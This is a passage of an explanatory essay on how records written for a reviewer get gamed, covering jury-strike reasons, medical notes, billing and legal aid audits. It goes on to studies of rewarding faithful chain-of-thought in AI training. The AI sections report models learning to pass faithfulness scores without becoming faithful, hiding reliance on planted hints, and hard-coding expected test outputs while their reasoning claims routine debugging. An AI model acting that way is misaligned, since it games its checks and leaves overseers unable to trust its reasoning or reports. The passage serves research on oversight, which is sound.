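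Tucker's lawyers said that a prosecutor with a genuine reason would not need a list of reasons someone else had prepared. The state replied that the sheet proved only that its prosecutors knew about *Batson* and knew their reasons had to be non-racial. One copy does have a handwritten instruction not to use race or gender.

In *State v. Tucker* (2023), the Supreme Court of North Carolina ruled for the state, holding that Tucker had raised the claim too late and that merely possessing a handout from an approved course does not suggest a racial motive. The court noted that nearly every item on the handout matched a reason courts had already accepted. The majority contrasted the handout with a Dallas prosecutors' manual from an earlier case that gave reasons for keeping minorities off juries.

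The Dallas manual did advise prosecutors on whom to strike, while the North Carolina sheet advised them on what to say about a strike. But advice on what to say is the more direct problem for anyone who has to judge a written reason. The court's point about accepted reasons also explains how such a list arises. Each time a court approves a reason, later prosecutors can learn which words will pass, much as a model in training learns from its scores.

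A long enough list also contains a true reason to strike almost any juror. Suppose, for example, that each of ten listed reasons fits one juror in five, independently of the others. The chance that at least one fits a given juror is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A prosecutor who had chosen jurors by race could then justify nearly nine strikes in ten with a reason that was true of the juror. Tucker's own side accepted that there are good reasons to strike almost anyone.

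None of this proves that Lang used the sheet that way, and some of the reasons Lang gave were strong. Another black juror, Debra Banner, fell asleep during jury selection. According to the transcript, Lang told her to wake up, and she replied that she had warned the court she did not do well early. She had also said that missing work without pay would make it hard to concentrate. But Lang also said that Banner rented her home and was not registered to vote, which supposedly showed a weak stake in the community. Tucker's lawyers say that Lang accepted white jurors for whom the same was true.

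If Banner's sleeping was a sufficient reason, the remark about her stake in the community was unnecessary. Giving several reasons makes it harder for a reviewer to tell which one mattered, and a reviewer who stops at the first sound reason may never examine the others.

Tucker also relied on a study by two Michigan State University law professors, which found, according to The Appeal, that Forsyth County prosecutors were more than twice as likely to strike black jurors in capital cases from 1990 to 2010. The court rejected the study, mainly because the study counted strikes from trials in which no court had found discrimination. That objection is statistically weak, because if judges tend to accept whatever reason a prosecutor gives, the lack of a finding is little evidence about the motive. The court objected more convincingly that a pattern across many prosecutors can't establish what one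 of them was thinking in 1996.

The same court had taken a harsher view of the sheet a year earlier. *Basics of Batson Challenges* (2025), a set of teaching slides from the UNC School of Government, presents the two opinions together. In *State v. Clegg* (2022), the Supreme Court of North Carolina called the sheet a "cheat sheet". The trial judge had found that both of the prosecutor's reasons for striking a black juror failed, yet had let the conviction stand, and the Supreme Court vacated it. When The Appeal published its article, before *Clegg*, no appeal court in North Carolina had ever ruled for a defendant on a *Batson* claim.

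### Rules that treat common reasons as suspect

Washington State tried a different approach in 2018 with General Rule 37, set out in Washington Courts' *GR 37 Jury Selection*. A judge must refuse a strike if an objective observer could view race or ethnicity as a factor in it. The rule defines this observer as someone who knows that unconscious bias, as well as deliberate discrimination, has kept people off juries. The judge doesn't have to find that the lawyer discriminated on purpose, so a strike can fail even if the lawyer sincerely believes the stated reason.

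The rule also presumes that seven reasons are invalid because of their history in the state:

- earlier contact with the police
- distrust of the police, or a belief that they engage in racial profiling
- a close relationship with someone who has been stopped, arrested or convicted
- living in a high-crime neighbourhood
- having a child outside marriage
- receiving state benefits
- not being a native English speaker

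Any of these reasons can be true of a juror, and a prosecutor may sincerely think they matter. The rule presumes them invalid because they are more often true of some racial groups than of others. A lawyer who relies on them can remove black jurors at a high rate without mentioning race.

A lawyer who wants to rely on a juror's behaviour, such as sleeping, poor eye contact or a bad attitude, must give the court and the other side reasonable notice so that they can check it. The reason fails unless the judge or the opposing lawyer confirms the behaviour. This rule covers much of what the North Carolina sheet listed under attitude and body language, which a transcript doesn't record. The judge or opposing lawyer would have had to confirm Lang's remark about Smalls's body language. Banner's sleeping would probably have been accepted as a reason, since she answered Lang on the record.

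California followed with Assembly Bill 3070, which took effect for criminal trials in January 2022. California Legislature's *CA AB3070* finds that many of the reasons lawyers routinely give are associated with stereotypes. A training bulletin for prosecutors, San Luis Obispo County's *AB 3070* (2022), calls the aim laudable and explains how much further the law goes than Washington's rule. The defence no longer has to start by pointing to signs of discrimination. A lawyer who gives one of the reasons the law presumes invalid must overcome that presumption with "clear and convincing" evidence, a demanding standard.

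The last of the 13 items on California's list is the broadest, because it covers any reason that applies equally to a juror from another group whom the same lawyer questioned but did not strike. Daily Journal's *New rules make peremptory challenges trickier and pricier* notes that the law has also applied to civil trials since January 2026.

The California Supreme Court first interpreted the law in July 2026. California Courts' *Confirmed Inattentiveness Insufficient to Support Peremptory* (2026) reports the court's holding that a lawyer who cites behaviour such as inattention must also explain why it matters to the case, even if the judge has confirmed that it happened. The law firm Horvitz & Levy says the ruling was unanimous. It targets reasons that are true but irrelevant, since the explanation is supposed to connect the confirmed fact to the lawyer's decision. A lawyer could learn to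 supply that connection in stock words too.

These rules will reject some sound reasons. A prosecutor may have a real and lawful worry about a juror whose relative the same office sent to prison. Justia's *California v. Jaime* concerns a juror whose cousin had been convicted of murder in the same courthouse, and the appeal court held that the prosecution had not overcome the presumption against its reason. Semel (2025), in *231.7 Case Summaries*, describes a ruling that a party can't use one presumptively invalid reason to rebut the presumption against another. Supporters of the rules accept these losses so that courts no longer have to infer a lawyer's motives.

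Appeal courts also review the judge's own record. In April 2026, a California appeal court overturned a conviction and a 26-year sentence because the trial judge had not assessed whether a reason given for a peremptory challenge was presumptively invalid, as Daily Journal's *Court finds trial judge erred in allowing peremptory challenge* (2026) reports. The statute requires a new trial after such an error, whether or not it affected the verdict. Horvitz & Levy describe a dissenting judge's view that this automatic remedy violates the state constitution, which allows reversal only for a miscarriage of justice.

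#### What is known about the effects

Reversals show that appeal courts enforce the new rules. In *State v. Tesfasilasye* (2022), for example, the Washington Supreme Court applied General Rule 37 to the strikes of two jurors whom the trial judge had let the prosecution remove. But reversals can't show whether juries have become more representative or whether lawyers now give more honest reasons. A lawyer who avoids the listed reasons may have stopped striking jurors on those grounds, or may still do so and word the reasons differently.

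Measuring the effect on juries is difficult because several states changed their rules at about the same time. Mestre (2023) compared criminal trials from 2016 to 2022 in King County, Washington, with trials in Maricopa County, Arizona, which was meant to show what happens without a reform. But Arizona abolished peremptory strikes on 1 January 2022, according to *The End of Batson* (Frampton and Osowski, 2024), so Maricopa had a more radical reform of its own in the last year of the data. *Using a Court Rule to Address Implicit Bias in Jury Selection* instead draws on interviews with Washington lawyers and judges. Interviews can reveal how lawyers and judges experienced the rule, but they are poorly placed to notice small changes in who serves.

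Only Arizona's solution removes the need to grade these reasons. Arizona has no peremptory strikes, so a lawyer who wants a juror removed has to persuade the judge that the juror can't be fair. The drawback is that lawyers can no longer act on a well-founded suspicion that they can't prove.

### A paragraph that fits every case

Judges also write for reviewers. In the United States, administrative law judges decide whether people who say they are too ill to work qualify for Social Security disability benefits. Federal courts can review these decisions, and they send many back because the explanation is inadequate. For years, judges commonly included a standard paragraph in their decisions. In it, the judge accepted that the claimant's condition could cause the symptoms described, but found the claimant's account of their severity not credible to the extent that it conflicted with the judge's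 assessment of what work the claimant could do.

In *Bjornson v. Astrue* (2012), the federal appeal court in Chicago criticised this template and sent the case back to the agency. Judge Richard Posner wrote that the template had the reasoning backwards. A judge usually has to decide how far to believe what a person says about pain or fatigue before deciding how much that person can work. The template seems to have the judge decide the person's ability to work first and then use that decision to test the person's honesty.

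Suppose a woman says that she can sit for only 20 minutes at a time, and the judge finds that she can sit for six hours a day. The template adds that her statement is not credible insofar as it conflicts with that finding. This follows automatically from the finding and doesn't explain why the judge chose six hours. The same words would fit a man with a heart condition who says he can't climb stairs. In the matching test for template collapse, a reader given the template paragraph could do no better than chance at picking the claimant it was written for.

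The template is a poor explanation, but it doesn't prove that the judge had no reasons. Later in 2012, in *Filus v. Astrue*, the same appeal court held that the paragraph does no harm if the judge gives specific reasons elsewhere in the decision. Reviewers of any record can sensibly treat stock text the same way, by ignoring it and asking whether the rest explains the result.

The agency stopped using the word "credibility" in 2016. Its newer standard wording refers to the medical and other evidence and to the reasons given in the decision, which removes the circular logic. But the new wording still fits every case, so the entire explanation has to be in the text it refers to.

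### Legal aid files and their auditors

English legal aid lawyers had their files reviewed much more systematically. From 1994, the Legal Aid Board, which paid for publicly funded legal work, awarded franchises to firms that met its quality standards. Avrom Sherr, Richard Moorhead and Alan Paterson had developed checklists for this, called transaction criteria, which they discuss in *Lawyers: The Quality Agenda* (1994). For each type of case, an auditor checked whether the file recorded the facts a competent adviser would collect, the advice given and the steps taken. The auditor did not have to be a lawyer, which made it practical to check many firms.

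Because this method checks only whether the file records advice, it can score bad advice above good advice. Suppose a woman who has lost her job has three months to bring a claim. Her solicitor tells her the wrong deadline and writes "advised on time limit" in the file, so the auditor ticks the box. A second solicitor explains the right deadline by telephone but makes no note, so the auditor leaves the box empty. The checklist may still do some good, because a solicitor who knows that the file must mention a deadline is less likely to forget to discuss one.

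In the peer review system that Sherr and Paterson later helped to develop, experienced practitioners in the same area of law read a sample of a firm's files and rated the work on a five-point scale, from excellence to failure in performance. A specialist can notice wrong advice, such as a wrong deadline, or a file that satisfies the checklist but never addresses the client's real problem. But a specialist costs far more than a clerk with a checklist, and two specialists may disagree. Peer review also doesn't help a solicitor who advised well but wrote nothing down, because the reviewer sees only the file.

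*Contesting Professionalism* (Moorhead, Sherr and Paterson, 2003) used peer review and other measures to compare solicitors with non-lawyer advisers. The non-lawyers generally did better, and specialisation predicted quality better than professional status did. Because peer review contributed to a finding that was unwelcome to the profession, the study is some evidence that the reviewers were not just rewarding files that looked like their own.

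Hilary Sommerlad is more critical of the whole system. In a 1999 article based on interviews with practitioners, Sommerlad describes legal aid's quality initiatives as a source of bureaucracy and surveillance. The interviews support the claim that audits changed how solicitors worked and how they felt about their work. Like the clinicians' accounts of defensive charting, they can't show how much of a typical file solicitors wrote only for the auditor.

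### What time records show and hide

Lawyers who charge by the hour usually record their time in six-minute units, with a short description of each task. The client, or an insurer paying for the client's defence, reads these entries to decide whether the bill is fair. In their billing guidelines, many large clients refuse to pay for clerical work, limit how many lawyers may attend a meeting and require a standard code for each task. Software checks the entries against the guidelines and flags those that seem to break them.

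Billing guidelines often prohibit block billing, in which a lawyer puts several tasks into one entry, such as "Review documents, call client, draft motion: 6.0 hours". The reader can't tell whether the call took ten minutes or two hours, and so can't judge whether any of the tasks took too long. Separate entries of 1.0, 0.5 and 4.5 hours would allow that judgement, provided the lawyer recorded the times while working. If the lawyer divides the six hours from memory at the end of the month, the entries look more precise but are no more accurate.

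Automated review puts similar pressure on word choice. A lawyer who has spent an hour putting exhibits in order might write "organise exhibits", which software could flag as clerical work. "Analyse exhibits for hearing" would probably pass. That description is better if the lawyer also studied the exhibits. Otherwise, the lawyer has replaced an honest entry with a false one to satisfy the guideline, and the client still pays for the hour.

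There is little evidence on the size of these effects. A committee of the State Bar of California has estimated that block billing may inflate recorded time by 10% to 30%. This is an informed estimate, not the result of an experiment in which lawyers recorded the same work both ways. A federal appeal court cited the committee's range in *Welch v. Metropolitan Life Insurance* (2007), where a trial judge had cut a lawyer's hours by 20% for block billing. The court agreed that a judge may reduce block-billed hours but objected that this judge had applied the cut to all the hours, although only about half were block-billed.

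William Ross, a law professor, has repeatedly surveyed American lawyers about their billing. In a survey published in 2007, more than half of respondents admitted they had sometimes done unnecessary work to increase their hours. Lawyers with strong views on billing may have been more likely to reply, so the share among all lawyers could be quite different.

Reviewers who read lawyers' billing descriptions cannot easily tell needless work from false records. Suppose one lawyer spends three hours on needless research and records three hours, while another spends one hour and records three. Only the second record is false, but the client overpays by at least two hours in both cases. Firms that sell invoice-review software tend to report how much they have cut from clients' bills, but that total does not show how much came from entries that were false, needless or merely badly worded.

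## Checking the record against what was done

A client who doubts the billing entry "Analyse exhibits for hearing" could ask for a log of when the lawyer opened each exhibit. The log is better evidence than the wording of the entry because a computer produced it automatically, whereas the lawyer wrote the entry to get the bill paid. A grader can check any reasoning record the same way, by collecting evidence that the writer did not prepare for the grader and scoring how well the record agrees with it. The R_record term in the training reward would then measure agreement with that evidence, so polished wording alone would not raise it.

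A grader comparing a record with what was done has to count both false entries and omissions. Suppose a doctor asks a patient about six symptoms, but the note lists seven, only five of which the doctor asked about. The note contains two false entries and omits one question. Penalising only false entries encourages doctors to write very little, while penalising only omissions encourages them to list everything.

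### Patients who are actors

Researchers can find out what happened in a consultation by sending in an actor with a hidden recorder. The actor learns a case, such as back pain or poorly controlled diabetes, and visits the doctor posing as an ordinary patient. The doctors have usually agreed beforehand to receive these visits but don't know which patients are actors. Afterwards, the researchers check the recording and the doctor's note separately against the same list of questions, examinations and advice.

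*How accurate is the medical record?* (Weiner, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compared 105 notes by 36 physicians with recordings of the visits, in which eight actors played four patient cases. The notes contained 636 errors, about six per note, and 90% of the notes had at least one. In 455 instances the physician left out something that had happened, and in 181 recorded something that had not.

The researchers also compared the billing level each note supported with the level the recording supported. The note supported a higher level in 21 visits and a lower one in 4. Forty notes qualified for level 4, compared with 23 recordings. Although omissions, which would normally lower the level, were two and a half times as common as false entries, the errors that affected payment mostly favoured the physicians. The study can't show whether the physicians intended this, since a template with a full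 list of negative findings would have the same effect.

A different team, Michael Weiner and colleagues (2024), found similar discrepancies in visits by real patients. With everyone's consent, they recorded 49 visits to 11 clinicians in clinics for American veterans. Although the clinicians knew about the camera, nearly half the notes referred to information or observations that reviewers could not find in the transcript. Psychosocial issues appeared in 92% of notes when the clinician raised them, but in only 45% when the patient did.

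The reviewers also rated the notes on a standard scale from 1 to 5. Internal consistency and comprehensibility got the highest ratings, while accuracy averaged 4.0 and thoroughness 3.7. A grader with only the notes could have judged the two highest-rated qualities but could not have found most of the omissions.

An actor's visit costs far more than reading a note, so a payer could check only a small sample. Suppose a false detail adds $30 to a fee and one visit in 1,000 is a test. The penalty for each false detail found would have to exceed $30,000 to outweigh the expected gain. Few payers could impose such a penalty, so sending actors is probably more useful for estimating how far notes can be trusted, or for giving doctors feedback, than for policing individual claims.

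### What an access log can settle

Some evidence is easier to get because electronic record systems already collect it. *Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care* explains that American privacy rules require these systems to keep an audit log. According to *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia*, the log records who entered the system, when and from where, and what they viewed, wrote, changed or printed. Ordinary users don't see it, but lawyers can use it in malpractice cases. It can show whether anyone altered a note after writing it, and whether a doctor opened an important note at once or hours later.

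A log can also show that a stock sentence such as "all prior records reviewed" is false. In *Electronic health record note review in an outpatient specialty clinic*, Chen, Hribar and colleagues (2021) studied the logs of 9,775 follow-up visits to an eye clinic. The doctors opened a median of one earlier note per visit, and on average 2.6% of the notes available. A claim to have reviewed the whole chart would rarely have been true, though opening so few notes may be good care, because the last note from the same clinic often contains what the doctor needs.

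The log is better at disproving a claim than at proving one. If a doctor never opened a scan report, they didn't read it in the system, though they may have heard the result from a colleague. But opening the report doesn't prove that they read it, so researchers have to check their interpretation of a log against direct observation. The log would also become less informative if a payer rewarded doctors for opening notes, since a doctor can open twenty notes in a minute without reading them.

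### Jurors to whom the same reason applied

Courts can't observe a prosecutor's thoughts, but they can look at what else the prosecutor did. In *Miller-El v. Dretke* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a 1986 murder trial in Dallas in which prosecutors struck 10 of the 11 eligible black potential jurors. One of the ten, Billy Jean Fields, supported the death penalty. The prosecutor claimed that Fields would not vote for death if the defendant could be rehabilitated, although Fields had said this would make no difference. But the prosecution accepted a white woman who said she believed in the death penalty for criminals who could not be rehabilitated.

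If doubts about rehabilitation were really why the prosecutor struck the first juror, the prosecutor should have struck the white woman too. The Court held that when the stated reason for striking a juror applies just as well to a similar juror of another race whom the prosecutor accepted, that is evidence of discrimination. Judges can therefore compare jurors at the third step of the *Batson* test, as well as consider the prosecutor's manner and the plausibility of the reason.

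The judges disagreed about how similar the two jurors must be. Justice Thomas, dissenting, argued that the accepted juror must match every reason the prosecutor gave. The majority thought this would make the test useless, because "potential jurors are not products of a set of cookie cutters". A calculation with made-up numbers supports the majority. If a prosecutor's reason fits one juror in five, it will fit 2.4 of 12 seated jurors on average, so there will usually be someone to compare. If the prosecutor gives three independent reasons, each just as common, only 0.1 of the 12 will match all three on average. Under the dissent's rule, a prosecutor could nearly always escape the comparison by adding reasons.

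The comparison also depends on having the same information about everyone. In *Flowers v. Mississippi* (2019), a prosecutor had tried Curtis Flowers six times for the same four murders and struck 41 of the 42 black potential jurors he could have struck. At the sixth trial, the prosecution asked the five black people it struck a total of 145 questions and asked the eleven white people who served a total of 12 questions. A person who answers 29 questions, the average for those five, will probably say something that a lawyer can cite as a reason for the strike, and it is hard to compare that answer with those of seated jurors who were asked about one question each.

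The Court treated the unequal questioning as evidence in itself. It also compared the jurors directly. The prosecution said it had struck one black woman, Carolyn Wright, partly because she knew several defence witnesses and had worked at the same store as the defendant's father. But it accepted two white bank employees who knew members of the defendant's family through their work, and did not question them individually about it.

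Simulatability tests apply the same logic by checking whether an explanation helps someone predict a model's answers to related questions. A prosecutor who says "I struck her because she knows the family" implies that other prospective jurors who know the family will be struck too. Likewise, a model that gives a glucose reading as its reason for diagnosing diabetes implies that it would change the diagnosis if the reading were normal.

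A judge can compare only the people called for jury service, and they differ in many ways at once. Researchers testing a model can instead change a single detail of a question and ask it many times.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) describes counterfactual simulation training, which rewards a model for chains of thought that help another model predict the first model's behaviour on altered inputs.

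### Rewarding reasoning that the answer depends on

A test of faithfulness may stop working once it becomes a reward. A doctor who doesn't know which patient is an actor can't prepare for the test, but a model in training faces the test at every attempt, and training strengthens whatever passes. Just as a prosecutor can add reasons and a doctor can open notes without reading them, a model may find ways to pass without becoming more faithful. If researchers then evaluate the model with the same score they rewarded, they can't tell whether it has become more faithful or has only learned to pass the test, so they need at least one measure they didn't use in training.

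Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, used two scores as rewards and so could check each against the other. Causal importance of reasoning (CIR) measures whether the model needs its chain of thought. The researchers cut the chain off at successive points, make the model answer, and compare the probability of its original answer at each point with the probability after the full chain:

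CIR = average over cut-off points *k* of JS(p_k, p_T)

p_k is the probability after *k* tokens, p_T is the probability after the whole chain, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. If the model gives its answer a probability of 0.95 throughout the chain, CIR is zero. If the probability is 0.1 for the first nine tenths of the chain and 0.95 after that, CIR is about 0.56 (with logarithms to base 2).

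Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) measures whether an outsider can follow the chain. The researchers delete the answer from the text and ask another model, GPT-4o-mini, to work it out twice, once with the original question and once without. SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. The test is lenient, since a chain can pass even if it omits steps or leads clearly to a wrong answer.

Training with the outcome reward alone did not reliably raise either score. When Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B this way on 40 kinds of puzzle, CIR fell on 19 and SR fell on 17. On puzzles where both scores ended low, a version trained to answer immediately did about as well as the version that wrote out its reasoning. The reasoning evidently contributed little on these puzzles, so the outcome reward did little to keep it accurate or complete.

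The researchers then added one score or the other to the outcome reward, with a weight of 1. Both CIR and SR rose, and accuracy stayed close to its level under the outcome reward alone. The extra reward did not reliably raise accuracy on puzzles the model could hardly solve. It also takes more computation, because the model has to answer at about ten cut-off points per attempt for CIR, and the second model has to answer twice for SR.

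A model could game either score. It could raise SR by copying the question into its reasoning, so that the second model always has it. Yu and colleagues tested for this with a stricter version that also removes paraphrases of the question, and the gains remained. A model could raise CIR by learning to answer badly whenever its chain is cut short, without reasoning any better. The best evidence against this is that training on one score generally raised the other, because answering badly after a cut-off wouldn't help GPT-4o-mini follow the text, and copying the question wouldn't make the model depend on its own chain.

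That evidence is encouraging but not conclusive, because scores like CIR can mislead even when no model has been trained on them. Jia and colleagues compared two models on science questions where a planted hint had changed the answer. Four other models judged that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. But the order was reversed on a measure of how much the answer shifted when the chain of thought was hidden. That measure resembles CIR, although CIR averages over many cut-off points. Two models are a small sample, and acknowledging a hint is only one aspect of faithfulness, but a developer who used such a measure as a reward might make the model's reasoning less faithful.

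Rewarding a record for its causal importance may make it faithful by changing how the model reaches its decision. If a model can solve a puzzle immediately, an accurate record might be a single line, but the reward favours a model that can't answer until it has written more. This may be useful for oversight, but it is different from getting the model to report the process it already uses.

Yu and colleagues also found an alternative that doesn't use a record score. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model to imitate reasoning written by a stronger model, o3-mini, on eight puzzles where CIR and SR had been close to zero. With 64 examples, CIR ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and SR at about 0.65 instead of less than 0.1. Accuracy also rose from about 30% to 50% or more. The later training rewarded only the answer, so it gave the model no incentive to game either score. But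 the method requires a stronger model whose reasoning is worth imitating.

### Rewarding steps that a source supports

When a question comes with documents, a grader can check each reasoning step against them. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) calls a step context-faithful if the documents support it or it follows logically from them. If a passage dates a bridge to 1932 and a step gives 1923, the step fails, even if the final answer is right. Of the human-checked chains in the paper's test set with at least one unsupported step, 49.5% still reached the correct answer, so a reward based only on the final answer would have reinforced those mistakes.

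Pham and colleagues trained a process reward model to recognise unsupported steps and added its score to a reward for correct answers. The table shows how much scores changed, in points out of 100, compared with rewarding correct answers alone. The answer scores are F1, which combines how much of the model's answer is right with how much of the right answer the model's answer includes.

| Size of model trained | Answers, logic questions | Answers, document questions | Supported steps, Qwen judge | Supported steps, Gemma judge |
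|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | +2.5 | +1.0 | +11.0 | +9.3 |
| 4 billion | +2.1 | +1.4 | +1.0 | +0.6 |
| 8 billion | +0.4 | +3.3 | +3.0 | +2.3 |

The answer scores are a separate check because they come from an answer key. They rose in all six comparisons, which makes it unlikely that the models had simply learned to write empty steps. The scores for supported steps are less independent, because the Qwen judge, Qwen3.5-27B, was one of three models that labelled the reward model's training data, and another was a Gemma model. Any mistake these model families share could pass from the labels into the reward and then into the evaluation.

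Padding is a risk because the judges' score is an average over steps. A chain with three supported steps out of four scores 75%. If the model adds four supported steps by quoting sentences from the documents, the score rises to 87.5%, although the unsupported step is still there. Answer scores wouldn't show this, but a count of unsupported steps per chain would.

Even a perfect score would not show why the model gave its answer. Pham and colleagues distinguish support in the documents from process faithfulness, which concerns the model's actual reasons. A step can be true to the documents without having influenced the answer, just as a doctor can chart a diagnosis that the patient does have but that had nothing to do with the visit. The reward makes the written argument more reliable, which is often what a reader of a summary or a legal answer wants, but it gives an auditor little information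 about how the model reached its answer.

### A critic for a driving model

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, applied the idea to a model that plans a car's path from camera images. Before choosing a path, the model describes the scene, gives a reason for its next move and names the move, such as yielding or turning right. The researchers check five links in this account:

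- from the image to the description
- from the description to the reason
- from the reason to the named move
- from the named move to the path
- from the reason directly to the path

The image and the path are evidence from outside the text. If the model writes that it will slow down for a cyclist and then plans to speed up, a grader can see the contradiction without examining the network.

The researchers trained a critic called Pinocchio to judge these links, using labels from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 100 accounts that four people had also labelled, Gemini's labels matched the human majority 87–95% of the time, depending on the link. They then trained the planning model on about 100,000 American driving scenes, with a reward that combined driving accuracy, Pinocchio's judgement and correct formatting. The table compares this model with models trained on other rewards, all tested on about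 20,000 scenes from Germany. Driving error is the average distance between the planned path and an expert's.

| What the reward favoured | Driving error | Accounts judged consistent overall |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 6.117 | 27.7% |
| Accurate driving only | 4.169 | 43.4% |
| Agreement with an expert's reasoning | 4.282 | 57.5% |
| Reasoning that predicts the chosen path | 5.546 | 25.0% |
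| Accurate driving and Pinocchio's judgement | 4.324 | 61.4% |

Pinocchio raised consistency by 18 points over rewarding accurate driving alone, but also increased driving error by 3.7%. Much of the benefit doesn't require a new critic, because the reward for accurate driving had already raised consistency by nearly 16 points, and comparing the model's reasoning with an expert's achieved most of the remaining gain. The expert comparison also kept descriptions more faithful to the image than Pinocchio did, though Pinocchio was better at making the path match the stated reason.

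In the fourth row, rewarding reasoning that predicts the chosen path left the model slightly less consistent than before and a much worse driver than the other rewards did, even though such reasoning seems close to the definition of a useful explanation. A poor implementation could explain this, but the result contrasts with the puzzle experiments, in which rewarding one measure of good reasoning also raised another.

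Gemini both supplied the labels for Pinocchio and judged the results in the table, so its judgments would expose a planning model that exploited mistakes peculiar to Pinocchio, but not one that exploited Gemini's own mistakes. The human check doesn't rule out the second problem, because people labelled accounts written before the planning model had trained against Pinocchio. A model can also become more consistent by writing vaguer accounts, since "the road ahead is clear" is compatible with many scenes and many paths.

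A second test came closer to an independent check. The researchers used Gemini to add hazards, such as fires and falling cyclists, to 66 scenes. Gemini, again acting as judge, then assessed whether both the reasoning and the path were appropriate to the hazard. This resembles the juror comparison, because a stated concern for safety should predict a different decision when a cyclist falls into the road. The model trained with Pinocchio passed in five scenes (7.6%), compared with three (4.5%) for the model trained only on accurate driving. The researchers describe a gain of 1.6 times over the strongest of the other models, but a difference of two scenes could easily be chance.

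### Changing the update instead of the reward

Jia and colleagues avoid the problem of a gamed score by leaving the reward unchanged. The model attempts each problem as usual, and only the answer or result earns reward. They instead change how the training algorithm learns from each attempt.

When a language model writes its answer, it can draw on both the chain of thought and the prompt itself. If the prompt contains a hint, the model can use it without mentioning it in the chain of thought. The researchers tried four ways of making the algorithm favour reliance on the chain of thought. The first blocks the answer's direct access to the prompt while the algorithm calculates the update. The second leaves that access in place but prevents learning from strengthening it. The third, called CoT Gradient, lets only the tokens in the chain of thought contribute directly to changes in the model's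 parameters. The fourth disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt, which makes it less reliable to use directly.

They tested the four methods on arithmetic problems that included a remark giving a Stanford professor's guess at the answer. The guess was right 75% of the time. Under ordinary training, a small Gemma model increasingly followed wrong guesses but seldom mentioned them. All four methods made it mention the guess much more often, and CoT Gradient also made it more accurate when the guess was wrong.

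Mentioning a guess doesn't prove that the written mention mattered. The researchers therefore changed the number in the prompt or in the chain of thought, and measured how far each change shifted the answer. If the shifts are *c* for the chain and *p* for the prompt, their index is

(*c* − *p*) / (*c* + *p*)

For example, shifts of 0.6 and 0.2 give an index of 0.5, which means the written number has more influence than the one in the prompt. Under ordinary training the index became increasingly negative, while under three of the four methods it stayed near zero or above. None of the methods rewarded mentioning the guess or a high index, so these two measures are the most independent evaluations among the four training studies.

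The methods made shortcuts easier to see but didn't necessarily remove them. In a second experiment, models had to repair faulty programs and earned reward for passing tests they could read. They learned to store the expected outputs in a table instead of fixing the fault. Their programs passed almost all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. Under ordinary training, the chain of thought described routine debugging and almost never revealed the table. With CoT Gradient and two of the other methods, the models often wrote out the table in the chain of thought first. The method that only prevented training from strengthening the direct view of the prompt didn't help here.

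The effect also carried over to a situation the model had not seen in training. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary mathematics problems without hints, then added wrong hints to 1,000 test problems. The CoT Gradient version followed the wrong hints about as often as the ordinary version, and was equally accurate when there were no hints. But when it followed a hint, the hint was detectable in its reasoning about 90% of the time, while hints became less detectable in the ordinary version's reasoning as training went on.

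The first two methods, which act on the direct link from the prompt to the answer, require a lot of computation because the amount grows with the square of the text's length, and the researchers could not use them in the mathematics experiment. CoT Gradient requires less computation but still needs changes to the training software. The largest model the researchers trained with any of these methods had 12 billion parameters, and its shortcuts were easy to recognise once written down. A model that works on a task for hours may use subtler shortcuts, which a reader could miss even in a chain of thought that describes them accurately.

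## Keeping some reasoning away from the grader

In February 1943, a tug sank in the Delaware River, and five of its nine crew drowned. The owners expected lawsuits, so they hired a law firm. One of its lawyers, Samuel Fortenbaugh, interviewed the four survivors, had them sign statements, and made notes of what some other witnesses said. When the estate of a drowned man sued, its lawyer demanded copies of the signed statements and a detailed account of any oral ones. Fortenbaugh and the owners refused. A trial court held them in contempt and ordered them jailed until they complied.

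In *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Fortenbaugh, a lawyer who had refused to give his preparatory papers to the opposing side. The Court reasoned that if opponents could read such papers on demand, "much of what is now put down in writing would remain unwritten". A better-informed grader would not solve this problem, because writers hold back out of fear of the reader. The Court's solution was to keep the papers from opponents.

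The protection covers work product, which includes interview notes, memoranda, letters and plans that a lawyer prepares with a lawsuit in mind, but it does not cover the facts in them. The tug's owners still had to answer questions about everything they knew, including what Fortenbaugh had learned for them. The other side could also interview the survivors or read their testimony from a public hearing.

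A court can still order a lawyer to hand over papers such as a witness's statement if the other side shows why it needs them, for example because the witness has died. The Court required the person asking to show that need, and the estate's lawyer had given no reason except wanting to make sure nothing was overlooked.

The lawyer's own thoughts get stronger protection. Blasie (2018) recounts how Congress and the courts wrote work-product rules into the federal rules of procedure several decades after *Hickman*. In *Upjohn Company v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that substantial need alone is not enough to obtain papers that reveal a lawyer's mental processes. A federal court in Iowa, quoted in McGuireWoods' *Attorney-Client Privilege/Work Product Case Summary Database*, called the immunity of such papers "almost absolute". The same database includes a 2017 appellate ruling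 that this protection also covers a lawyer's memory of a witness interview, whether or not the lawyer took notes.

Justice Jackson, who agreed with the result in *Hickman*, added an argument about accuracy. The estate wanted Fortenbaugh to write a new account of what witnesses had said, and Jackson thought such an account would be full of the lawyer's own inferences. Opposing lawyers would use every difference between the account and a witness's testimony to claim that either the lawyer or the witness was lying. A lawyer who expected this would presumably write as little as possible.

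The Court offered no evidence that lawyers would write less, and its prediction is hard to test because researchers can't read the protected papers either. The prosecutors in Timothy Foster's case probably would not have written their private notes if they had expected a judge to read them, which fits the Court's prediction. But keeping the notes private also concealed the evidence that the prosecutors' stated reasons were false.

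### Confidential reports in hospitals and aviation

Hospital peer review, in which doctors examine a colleague's work after something has gone wrong, has a similar protection. In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a federal court refused to give a patient's family the minutes of staff meetings about the patient's death. It thought doctors would not criticise one another honestly if a malpractice lawyer could quote them. American states have since passed laws that protect such discussions to varying degrees. The patient's chart stays available, much as the facts did in *Hickman*.

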